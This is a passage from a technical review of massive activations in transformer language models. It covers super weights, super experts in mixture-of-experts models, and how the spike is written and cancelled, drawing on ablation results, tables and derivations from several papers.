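Image models allow a more direct test of the hub hypothesis. Some of them have extra tokens called registers, which correspond to no part of the image. The researchers who introduced registers proposed that they gather information about the whole image, as a hub would. Sun and colleagues replaced every register with its average at the output of every layer, in four models of different sizes. Accuracy at recognizing objects changed by at most 0.2 points. This suggests that the registers gathered little or nothing that the task needed, although tasks that depend on finer detail might give different results.

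### What a constant can still do

A constant can play a part in a computation that varies. Massive activations draw attention to the tokens that hold them, and those tokens have unusually small value vectors. If a head gives a share $p$ of its attention to a spike token with value $v_s$, and the rest of its attention yields an average value $\bar v$, its output is

$$p\,v_s+(1-p)\,\bar v \approx (1-p)\,\bar v$$

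The spike token therefore controls how strongly everything else the head reads comes through. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, found that the share $p$ ranged from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens in Llama-2-7B. By this formula, the rest of the text comes through at between 80% and 5% of full strength. They argue that massive activations scale attention to suit the context, rather than acting as a fixed bias, as Sun and colleagues hold. In small GPT-2 models that they trained from scratch, the outliers still formed when they added a fixed bias to attention, but not when they added a context-dependent scaling factor.

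This objection shows that a constant can be useful, but not that the spike token is a hub. Only the query of the token reading it varies. The spike token supplies the same key and value each time, so it carries no information from one part of the text to another.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also defends a functional role. Its experiment gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected stream for reading out their answers. The paper reports that the models rebuilt the usual spike inside that stream, on the start token and in a fixed channel. Training evidently favours such a value under more than one design. The spike could reappear in this way whether it serves as a useful constant or carries useful information.

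A more serious gap is that the evidence doesn't show whether the model uses the location of the spikes. Mean replacement leaves each spike where it was, and Chen and colleagues' method also locates the spike tokens separately in each text. Unlike the first token, the first period or newline appears in a different place from text to text, so a spike there could help mark where a sentence or line ended.

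In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) describe how a model might use this kind of information. In a head in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium, two tokens received most of the attention from later tokens. Tokens that attended to the same one of these two received a common addition to their hidden states, and they still formed recognizable groups in layer 17. They suggest that the fixed-bias account is right about the first token, while later spikes tag stretches of text. Their direct evidence for the groups comes from visualizing individual prompts. They also found that compression methods that lost some of these attention patterns did worse when the prompt contained worked examples, but the methods differed in other ways too.

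These results also don't cover unusual text. The averages and perplexity scores both come from ordinary prose, and a value that is constant there might change on inputs that neither dataset contains.

### Models that hardly need their massive activations

The collapse seen in Llama 2 does not happen in every model. Owen and colleagues examined 18 models, one of which, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. They computed separate averages for the first token and for all later tokens, because the values differ greatly in size between the two. The table shows perplexity on WikiText for some of these models, with a start-of-text token included.

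| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26.2 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
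| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The last column supports Sun and colleagues in every row, but the middle column supports them only in some, because the damage from zeroing ranges from none to total collapse. Neither model size nor model family predicts how much damage it does. Among the Gemma 3 models, zeroing raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in the 4-billion-parameter version, but only from 9.79 to 10.21 in the 1-billion version and from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12-billion version.

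Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell the two groups apart. They found only a weak pattern, in which damage tends to be worst in models where the values rise sharply in the first few layers, stay level and drop sharply at the end. This pattern suggests that some of the harmless cases may result from the way the values were zeroed. In Phi-2 and OPT the values build up gradually over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they rise in several steps. Zeroing them once, where they first appear, may remove only the first part and let later layers add the rest. Zeroing them in every layer would settle whether these models can do without them.

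Without the start-of-text token, Gemma-7B forms no massive activations, and its perplexity rises from 6.40 to about 300 million even though no activations have been altered. The lack of massive activations would explain this rise, but so would the loss of a token that the model had always seen in training.

Mean replacement slightly harmed performance in a few cases. In Gemma-3-4B without a start-of-text token, it raised perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00. The variation in the activations could matter in that model. The averaging method could also explain the increase, because Owen and colleagues used a single average for all positions after the first, and they found massive activations in Gemma-3-4B on ordinary words as well as punctuation.

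### Robustness to small changes

Another proposal gives large activations a different job. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that they keep a network's output steady when its input changes slightly. Their theory concerns neurons that output zero until their weighted input $w\cdot x+b$ becomes positive. The distance from a hidden state $x$ to the point where such a neuron switches is

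$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If one channel holds 1,000 and the neuron's weight for it is 0.01, that channel contributes 10 to the sum. A disturbance that shifts the sum by 1 or 2 then can't switch the neuron, unless the other channels cancel the 10. With fewer neurons close to switching, the network responds to small changes more simply and predictably.

Fahradyan and colleagues followed Pythia-1.4B, an open model with saved checkpoints, through its training. As its largest activations grew, fewer neurons were close to switching, and the model kept more of its correct predictions when an attack made small changes to the vectors representing the input tokens. They then zeroed the largest activations in smaller trained models and compared the effect with that of zeroing random ones.

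| Model | Set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT, trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Small GPT, trained on Shakespeare | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Small GPT, trained on Shakespeare | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

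Zeroing the largest values also cuts ordinary accuracy by half or more, so the loss of robustness may be one effect of general damage to the model. Setting them to their average here as well would have tested whether a constant is enough to provide robustness, as the formula suggests.

In one of their smaller experiments, on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the large activations did carry information about the input, unlike those in Llama 2. Their positions were the same for images of the same digit and differed between digits. However, this is a simple network without attention, and the pattern was in the input to its last layer, where the classes have to separate.

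It is doubtful that the account applies to Llama 2. Fahradyan and colleagues measured the three largest activations in each hidden state and averaged them over all tokens. In Pythia, every token has large values, so they resemble outlier features more than spikes on one or two tokens. The theory also leaves out attention and normalization. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, so a spike on Llama 2's first token can keep only that token's neurons from switching. The model makes its later predictions from other tokens. The team acknowledges that not every token in Llama 2 has large values, and proposes testing whether such models are easier to attack.

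## The super weight: one parameter whose removal breaks a model

Massive activations appear abruptly in the output of one early layer. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced them to individual weights. In Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B, the weight responsible is the entry in row 3968 and column 7003 of the down-projection in layer 2 (the third layer, since they count from zero). When they set this weight, one of nearly seven billion, to zero, the model produced gibberish.

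### One weight against 7,000

As a control, Yu and colleagues set the 7,000 largest other weights to zero, including some larger than the super weight. Accuracy in the table is the average over seven tests of common sense, science and word prediction.

| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211 | 764 |
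| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |

Guessing would average about 29%, so the damaged model still does slightly better than chance. It retains some ability to rank answers that the test supplies. But on LAMBADA, where the model has to produce the last word of a passage itself, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

The control shows that the size of the weight doesn't explain the damage. It controls less well for the size of the weight's effect, which also depends on the neuron value the weight multiplies, because most of the 7,000 control weights probably multiply values of ordinary size.

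### How to find a super weight

For token $i$ and channel $j$, the down-projection computes

$$Y_{ij}=\sum_k X_{ik}W_{jk}$$

where $X_{ik}$ is the value of neuron $k$ on that token and $W_{jk}$ is the weight from that neuron to the channel. Most of the products are tiny and have mixed signs, so they largely cancel. Suppose a typical neuron has a value of 0.1 and a typical weight is 0.02. With random signs, 11,007 such products add up to only about 0.2. If the one remaining neuron has a value of 400 and its weight is 1, their product is 400, and $Y_{ij}\approx X_{ik}W_{jk}$.

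Both factors have to be large. A weight of 1 on a typical neuron would add only 0.1 to the channel, and a neuron at 400 with a typical weight would add 8. Yu and colleagues therefore search for the two spikes together:

1. Run one short prompt through the model. At every layer, record the largest value that enters the down-projection and the largest value that leaves it.
2. Find a layer where both values jump. In Llama-7B this happens in layer 2.
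3. Read off the positions. The input spike is in neuron 7003, which gives the column of the weight, and the output spike is in channel 3968, which gives the row.
4. Set that weight to zero and repeat until the largest activations have mostly disappeared.

A single prompt is enough to find super weights only if the same weights produce the spikes on every text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag tested this on OLMo-1B, a small open model, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages (*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, 2026). The same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on every passage. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so a weight may produce a spike on every text without being critical.

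The super weights of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B lie in rows 2533 and 4743 respectively, which are channels where Sun and colleagues found massive activations. The link is causal, at least in Llama-7B, where zeroing the super weight cut the massive activation by 75%. The remaining quarter must come from other weights.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same search to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image and text model built on Llama 2. It found two super weights, in rows 1415 and 2533 of column 7890, so one neuron writes to both channels with massive activations. This would explain why the two values in Llama-2-7B have nearly the same relative spread across texts, since each is the same neuron's value multiplied by a fixed weight.

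In graph terms, a weight is a link between one neuron and one channel, so it can't be a hub, although the channel it writes to could be. The third test requires many different components to write to a hub. In the nine models that Yu and colleagues list, only one to four neurons create the spikes, usually in the first few layers, before most of the network has written anything. A spike on the first token can combine even less information, because later tokens can't affect it.

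### Restoring the activation

If the super weight matters only because it creates the massive activation, putting the activation back should repair the model. Yu and colleagues tested this by zeroing the weight and then restoring the activation at the layer where it first appears.

| Llama-7B | Intact | Weight zeroed | Weight zeroed, activation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81% | 19.80% | 26.60% |
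| ARC-Easy | 75.29% | 39.60% | 54.63% |
| HellaSwag | 56.93% | 30.68% | 56.93% |
| LAMBADA | 73.51% | 0.52% | 12.79% |
| PIQA | 78.67% | 59.90% | 67.95% |
| SciQ | 94.60% | 39.40% | 61.70% |
| Winogrande | 70.01% | 56.12% | 70.01% |
| Mean accuracy | 70.11% | 35.14% | 50.09% |
| Perplexity, WikiText | 5.67 | 1,211 | 721 |

They report that the activation accounts for about 42% of the lost accuracy. Their text gives the restored average as 49.94%, slightly below the figure in their table, and the calculation is

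$$\frac{49.94-35.14}{70.11-35.14}=\frac{14.80}{34.97}\approx 42\%$$

The true share recovered may be lower. On HellaSwag and Winogrande, the restored model matches the intact one to the second decimal place, which is hard to believe of a model with a perplexity of 721. Those two scores may be a copying error. Over the other five tests, the same calculation gives 31%. The model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, rises from 1.74 to 7.10 when the weight is set to zero and falls only to 6.58 when the activation is restored, a recovery of about 10%. The C4 figures give the same result.

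The formula for $Y_{ij}$ shows that zeroing $W_{jk}$ changes channel $j$ on every token but no other channel in that layer's output. If Yu and colleagues had restored channel 3968 on all tokens, every later layer would have received the same input as in the intact model. So, if the value they restored was accurate, the remaining damage must come from channel 3968 on the tokens they did not restore.

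One possibility is that Llama-7B, like Llama-2-7B, has a second spike on the first period or newline, which would still be missing after a single activation is restored. The other possibility, which is more interesting for the hub hypothesis, is that neuron 7003 may take modest values on ordinary tokens, which the super weight would amplify into variation that later layers use.

Sun and colleagues' experiment, which replaced massive activations with their means, doesn't rule this out, because it left the super weight in place and the channel kept its normal values on all other tokens.

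The second test would need a slightly different experiment for a super weight. A weight is already a constant, so the experiment would have to average its contribution, $X_{ik}W_{jk}$. Replacing this product with its average, separately for spike tokens and ordinary tokens, would show whether the model needs the product to vary within either group. Without that experiment, the evidence indicates that the spike can be a constant, but the channel's role on other tokens is still unknown.

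### More common words, and a larger weight

Zeroing the super weight also changes which words Llama-7B predicts. Across 500 LAMBADA passages, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while a period became about five times as likely and a comma about ten times. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, very common words with little meaning of their own.

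A simpler explanation is that a model falls back on how common each word is when it can no longer use the context. BERT also filled gaps with more common words after Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outlier channels. Showing that removing the super weight specifically affects stopwords would require comparing it with other damage that raises perplexity by as much.

Yu and colleagues also enlarged the super weight by factors of up to 3. The best factor raised average accuracy from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama-7B, and by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 percentage points in Llama-13B, Llama-30B and Mistral-7B. They chose the best factor using the same tests that measured these gains, so gains this small could be due to chance.

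A larger weight does no harm at these settings, which is more informative. Normalization would explain this, since it cancels most of a spike's growth.

### Large weights that don't matter

Subramanian and colleagues tested ten models. In five, they zeroed super weights at coordinates listed by Yu and colleagues, although they used only two of the four listed for OLMo-7B. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights.

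| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after | ARC-Easy, before | ARC-Easy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2, by spikes | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2, by spikes | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6, by spikes | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1, by spikes | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3, by spikes | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |
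| Llama-3.1-8B | 2, by size | 8.92 | 8.92 | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2, by size | 9.51 | 9.51 | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2, by size | 11.96 | 11.96 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2, by size | 12.21 | 12.21 | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2, by size | 24.08 | 24.04 | 85.9% | 85.8% |

The first five rows are a strong replication. They also show that a badly damaged model can still answer many multiple-choice questions correctly. OLMo-7B gets 60.5% right at a perplexity of 42,024 because it only has to rank four given answers.

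Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the other five rows that pruning super weights doesn't damage all language models. This doesn't follow, because the two groups differ in the search rule as well as in the models. The results do show that a weight's size is a poor guide to how much damage removing it causes. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, and zeroing them has no effect. The formula predicts this for a large weight on a neuron with small activations.

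At least one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, has super weights. Su and colleagues searched it for spikes and found four, all in layer 1 and column 1417. When they zeroed these weights and asked the model to solve $3x+7=25$, it endlessly repeated word fragments. It still answered correctly when they zeroed random weights instead. One question is limited evidence, but the failure is unmistakable. The other four models have not been searched in the same way, so we don't know whether they have super weights.

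### Training only the important weights

Subramanian and colleagues also asked whether such important weights are good ones to fine-tune. They froze all of OLMo-1B except a chosen set of weights, trained those on science questions from ARC-Easy, and tested the model on new questions of the same kind.

| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Number | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Top "super weights" | 100 | 25.30% |
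| Top "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Top "super weights" and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank update to the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the selected weights reduced the model's performance to chance, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved it. OLMo-7B's score also fell, from 73.3% to about 26%. The comparison with random weights comes from a single training run.

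Few of these 4,096 weights can be super weights in Yu and colleagues' sense, because only 58 positions in OLMo-1B produced one of the largest spikes in the check on 1,000 passages. The paper also describes the selection inconsistently, as a ranking by size in its methods section but as coordinates found from spikes in its list of limitations. The safest reading is that training only a model's largest weights is harmful.

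The cause is uncertain. One appendix attributes the collapse to large gradients that lead to large updates, which make the gradients larger. Another argues that the optimizer suppresses updates to exactly these weights.

Training true super weights can be expected to cause trouble for a more basic reason, because changing a weight shifts the channel in proportion to the neuron's value. A change of 0.01 shifts the channel by 4 if the neuron's value is 400, but by only 0.001 if the value is 0.1. This would happen whether the channel carried a constant that the rest of the network had adapted to or a message that varied with the text, so the training results don't favour either explanation.

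The online post *Superweight Surgery* describes an experiment that is more relevant to the fourth test. Training a small patch of nearby parameters recovered around 93% of the performance that OLMo-1B lost when its super weight was deleted. The patch reached a similar result through a different circuit, spread over more parameters, rather than relearning the missing weight. The fourth test remains open because OLMo-1B, like the BERT models that recovered during fine-tuning, was originally trained with the unit present.

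### Super experts

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces each feed-forward block with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token. Su and colleagues looked for experts in these models whose down-projections produce extreme values in the layers where massive activations form. They called these super experts and removed them by skipping them whenever the router selected them. As a control, they removed the same number of random experts from the same layers.

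| Model | Super experts | Perplexity, intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 6.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.36 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 3.85 |

This is a better control than the 7,000 large weights because it matches the number, kind and layer of the units removed. Perplexity understates the damage in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. The model's average score on five science, mathematics and programming tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8% because it repeated itself until it ran out of space.

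Producing extreme values does not by itself make an expert important to the model either. Some experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B also produce them, but removing three of these experts raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

The super experts pass the first test, but their inputs don't look like those of a hub. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives them exceptionally high scores on the first token and spreads its scores much more evenly on other tokens. All three are in layers 1 to 3, and each adds to the same spike on the first token, which can't attend to the rest of the text.

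Su and colleagues propose that the damage comes from the loss of attention sinks. Removing the three experts eliminated the massive activations in Qwen3-30B-A3B and cut later tokens' attention to the first token by around 90%. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing super weights destroyed the model's performance but left the attention sinks in place. The results may differ because a quarter of the massive activation remained in Llama-7B, possibly enough to keep drawing attention to the first token. If so, losing the sinks can't fully explain the damage in that model.

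Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for individual super weights in several mixture-of-experts models, counting a weight as a candidate if the input and output spikes both exceeded 50. Every model had candidates, but only Qwen3's text became incoherent when they were zeroed. The critical weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Some of the other spikes appeared with the original demonstration prompt but disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts, so a search with a single prompt can produce false candidates.

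The two groups disagree about how Qwen3 behaves without its super weights. Su and colleagues saw it write until it reached the length limit. From this, and from their finding that features linked to the super weights in Llama-3.2-1B respond strongly to the end-of-text token, they concluded that the model loses the ability to recognize where to stop. Wesel found that, at ordinary settings, the model often stopped immediately and the probability of the end-of-text token rose by 16%. Removing the same few weights had opposite effects in the two experiments, so it is doubtful that their function is to regulate length.

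Wesel suggests that mixture-of-experts models rarely depend on one weight because their training spreads work across experts, and that Qwen3 is an exception because it balances the load over much larger batches, which lets its experts specialize more. Wesel has not tested this idea. After Wesel zeroed the candidates, some spikes remained in either the input or the output of a down-projection, but never in both. An output spike without an input spike can't be the product of one huge neuron value and one large weight. It could be the sum of many moderate products, in which case no single weight would be critical, but a group of neurons might be, and the search could miss it.

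## How a massive activation is made, carried and cancelled

The super weight marks the point where the spike enters Llama-2-7B, but it doesn't explain why the spike lands on the first token, why it lasts or what removes it before the output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the largest values through models of the Llama and Qwen families, block by block. (The lead author is a different Sun from the one who led the 2024 experiments with zeros and averages.)

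### Rise, plateau and fall

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which makes 64 blocks in total. Through the first three blocks, the first token's hidden state is about as large as any other token's. Block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, then adds values in the thousands to the spike channels. Block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the hidden state to its normal range.

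| Model | Blocks | Blocks that write the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Only feed-forward blocks write the spike, but attention blocks help to cancel it in four of the six models.

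The residual stream carries the spike through the middle blocks, so nothing has to maintain it there. These blocks also add to the spike channels, but their additions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, or about 3 to 26 for a spike of 2,557.

The model probably has to cancel the spike because it predicts the second token from the first token's final hidden state. That state goes through one last normalization before the prediction. If the spike were still there, the normalization would shrink everything the state holds about the first token to almost nothing.

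### A quadratic amplifier

Most recent models use a feed-forward design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. Let $h$ be the normalized hidden state of one token. Neuron $i$ has a gate vector $g_i$ and an "up" vector $u_i$, and $D_{ki}$ is the down-projection weight from neuron $i$ to channel $k$. The block's output in channel $k$ is

$$F_k(h)=\sum_i D_{ki}\,\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

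The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, turning 5 into 4.97, and reduces large negative numbers almost to zero, turning −5 into −0.03.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for spike tokens in Llama-2-7B, the gate values pass through SiLU nearly unchanged. Replacing $\text{SiLU}(z)$ by $z$ then gives a quadratic form, which is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input channels:

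$$F_k(h)\approx\sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h)=h^\top U_k h,\qquad U_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top$$

Swapping the two factors in each product doesn't change the result, so only the symmetric part of the matrix matters, $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ of length 1, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_m$, and the quadratic form splits along them:

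$$h^\top S_k h=\sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m\cdot h)^2$$

In ordinary channels, no eigenvalue stands out. In the spike channels, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and its eigenvector $s$ is nearly the same in all of them. Everything else in the sum is negligible, which leaves

$$F_k(h)\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and $d$ is the number of channels. The factor $d$ appears because RMSNorm scales every hidden state to length $\sqrt d$, once the learned gains have been folded into the next weight matrix.

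The paper prints this last step as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which omits the square in the line above it. With 4,096 channels and a cosine of 0.5, the correct multiplier is 1,024, but the printed formula gives 32. The square also makes the block much more selective, because lowering the cosine from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the output to a hundredth rather than a tenth.

This explains why massive activations occur only in the few channels with a huge $\lambda_k$. The activations rise together because their channels share the direction $s$. The ratio between any two of them is fixed across tokens because it equals the ratio of their eigenvalues.

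A single neuron can act as such an amplifier if its gate and up vectors point in nearly the same direction and its $D_{ki}$ is large. Then $g_iu_i^\top$ is close to a multiple of $ss^\top$, and $D_{ki}$ passes the result to channel $k$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this arrangement in the weights of Llama-2-7B, where the large $D_{ki}$ is what Yu and colleagues call a super weight. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that neuron 7890 has exceptionally long gate and up vectors. Both super weights that Su and colleagues found in LLaVA belong to this neuron.

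*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) had already traced the spike to neurons in one early block. In Llama-3-8B, it zeroed the gate and up weights of every neuron in that block except the five with the largest values on the start marker. Average accuracy on five tests fell only from 73.0% to 71.0%, so the block seems to contribute to those tests mostly by writing the spike. Average perplexity, however, rose from 8.2 to 21.0. The same change did more harm in Llama-3-70B, where average accuracy fell from 80.1% to 59.4%.

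### Why almost any first token spikes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary token in first position in seven models. The share that produced a spike ranged from 98.4% in the two Qwen2.5 models to 99.9% in the two Qwen3 models. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced one. The same tokens rarely spiked in later positions. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose starting vectors had hardly changed from their random initial values.

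The position matters because the first token can attend only to itself. Every head gives it a weight of 1, so the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map, the same for every text:

$$\text{Attention}(h)=\sum_{\text{heads}} W_O^\top W_V^\top h$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices that produce a head's values and its output. Training can shape this map so that it turns nearly any token towards $s$, without interference from other tokens.

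Li, Jiang and colleagues emphasize that the first token receives its own value vector undiluted, whereas a later token receives a weighted average of several value vectors. Averaging $n$ unrelated vectors with equal weights cuts their variance to $1/n$. To test whether this difference causes attention sinks, they stopped the token at position 10 of a text from attending to anything before it. That token became a new attention sink in both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

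They also left the attention pattern unchanged and multiplied the difference between one token's attention output and the average. The more they amplified this difference, the more attention the token received. Multiplying the whole output vector, including the average, by the same factor did not produce a sink, so size alone does not trigger one. Both experiments measured attention rather than the spike itself, but the two appear together in these models.

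Periods and newlines reach the same state in a different way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the starting vectors of these tokens are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's learned gains, which makes the vectors unusually large after normalization. Early attention heads then give most of their weight to the token itself, whatever comes before it, so the token is almost as isolated as the first token.

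The 98% figure comes only from Llama and Qwen models. Oh and colleagues found an exception in Mistral-7B, where a text with no start marker spiked on the first period rather than on the first token. Adding the marker at the beginning moved the spike from the period to the marker.

### One channel or one direction?

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption that the gate is nearly linear. They fed random tokens to six models and compared the first token's gate values before and after SiLU. If SiLU changed nothing, the two vectors of gate values would have a cosine similarity and a length ratio of 1.

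| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio | Gating channel | Main neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | 2427, 198 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | 1417 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | 0, 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | 11696, 1368 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | 5601, 3295, 3750 |

The paper concludes that the assumption holds, approximately, only in Llama-2-7B. The two Qwen-based models at the bottom clearly violate it, but DeepSeek-R1-8B is close to Llama-2-7B, and the paper sets no threshold. The scores also cover every neuron in the block, while the spike depends on one to three. If thousands of other neurons have negative gate values, SiLU will flatten them and lower both scores without affecting the spike. The quadratic account needs the gate to be nearly linear for the neurons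 that produce the spike, which these scores don't measure.

Mao and colleagues instead trace the spike to a single input channel, which they call the gating channel. They looked at the normalized input to the block that writes the spike in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 channels. In one random sequence, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and less than 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894.

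To see whether this value was enough to cause the spike, they replaced the whole input with random numbers from a Pareto distribution, which produces a few very large values, and gave each a random sign. Then they swapped the largest number into channel 894. The block produced massive activations of about 400 with the most extreme distribution they tried and about 40 with the mildest. Swapping the largest number into channel 0 or channel 1742 instead did not produce them. They tested only two of the 2,047 other channels, but because the input was random, the result shows that the spike doesn't depend on what the token means.

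Their theorem describes what happens when one channel becomes very large. Write the input as $h=x\,e_i+\bar h$, where $x$ is the value in channel $i$, $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in that channel and zeros elsewhere, and $\bar h$ holds all the other channels. As $x$ grows,

$$F(h)=x^2\sum_j\alpha_j\,\omega_j+o(x^2),\qquad \alpha_j=\begin{cases}g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,\lVert D_{:j}\rVert & \text{if } g_{ji}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

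Here $g_{ji}$ and $u_{ji}$ are neuron $j$'s gate and up weights for channel $i$, $D_{:j}$ is the neuron's column in the down-projection, $\omega_j$ is that column scaled to length 1, and $o(x^2)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $x^2$.

The proof treats each neuron separately. A neuron's gate value is $g_{ji}x$ plus a constant from the other channels. If $g_{ji}$ is positive, a large $x$ pushes the gate into the range where SiLU is nearly linear. The up value also grows in proportion to $x$, so the product of the gate and up values grows as $x^2$. If $g_{ji}$ is negative, the gate closes. The output therefore becomes a mixture of a few columns of the down-projection, and it is spiky if those columns are.

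For channel 894, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$. Su and colleagues found all four super weights of Llama-3.2-1B in this neuron's column, so two different methods lead to the same neuron.

The theorem holds in a limit that real inputs may not approach. RMSNorm caps every channel at $\sqrt{2048}\approx45$ before the learned gains, and the measured value is only 8.8. Another experiment in the paper suggests the other channels still matter at that size. In ten ordinary sentences, Mao and colleagues set channel 894 of the first token to a range of values and measured the share of attention the token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 at the normal value and stayed there down to −2.5. It dropped to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations had disappeared.

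Setting the gating channel to zero does not remove the sink, which suggests that this channel alone does not control the spike. The other channels probably keep the neuron's gate open, with a combined effect equal to that of a value between 2.5 and 7.5 in channel 894.

The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. In both, the output grows as the square of the input's projection on a fixed direction, and the gating channel looks like the largest single component of that direction. The purely quadratic version wrongly ignores the input's sign, because $(s\cdot h)^2$ is the same for $h$ and $-h$, while a real gate closes for one of them. This is why the gating channel must be large and positive in some models and large and negative in others.

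The size of the gating channel comes partly from the normalization step just before the block. Shi and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B that this step enlarges the first token's vector far more than the others in the layer where the spike forms, but not in earlier layers. Without its learned gains, RMSNorm would give all token vectors the same length. The first token's vector comes out longer because more of it lies in channels with large gains.

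### From spike to attention sink

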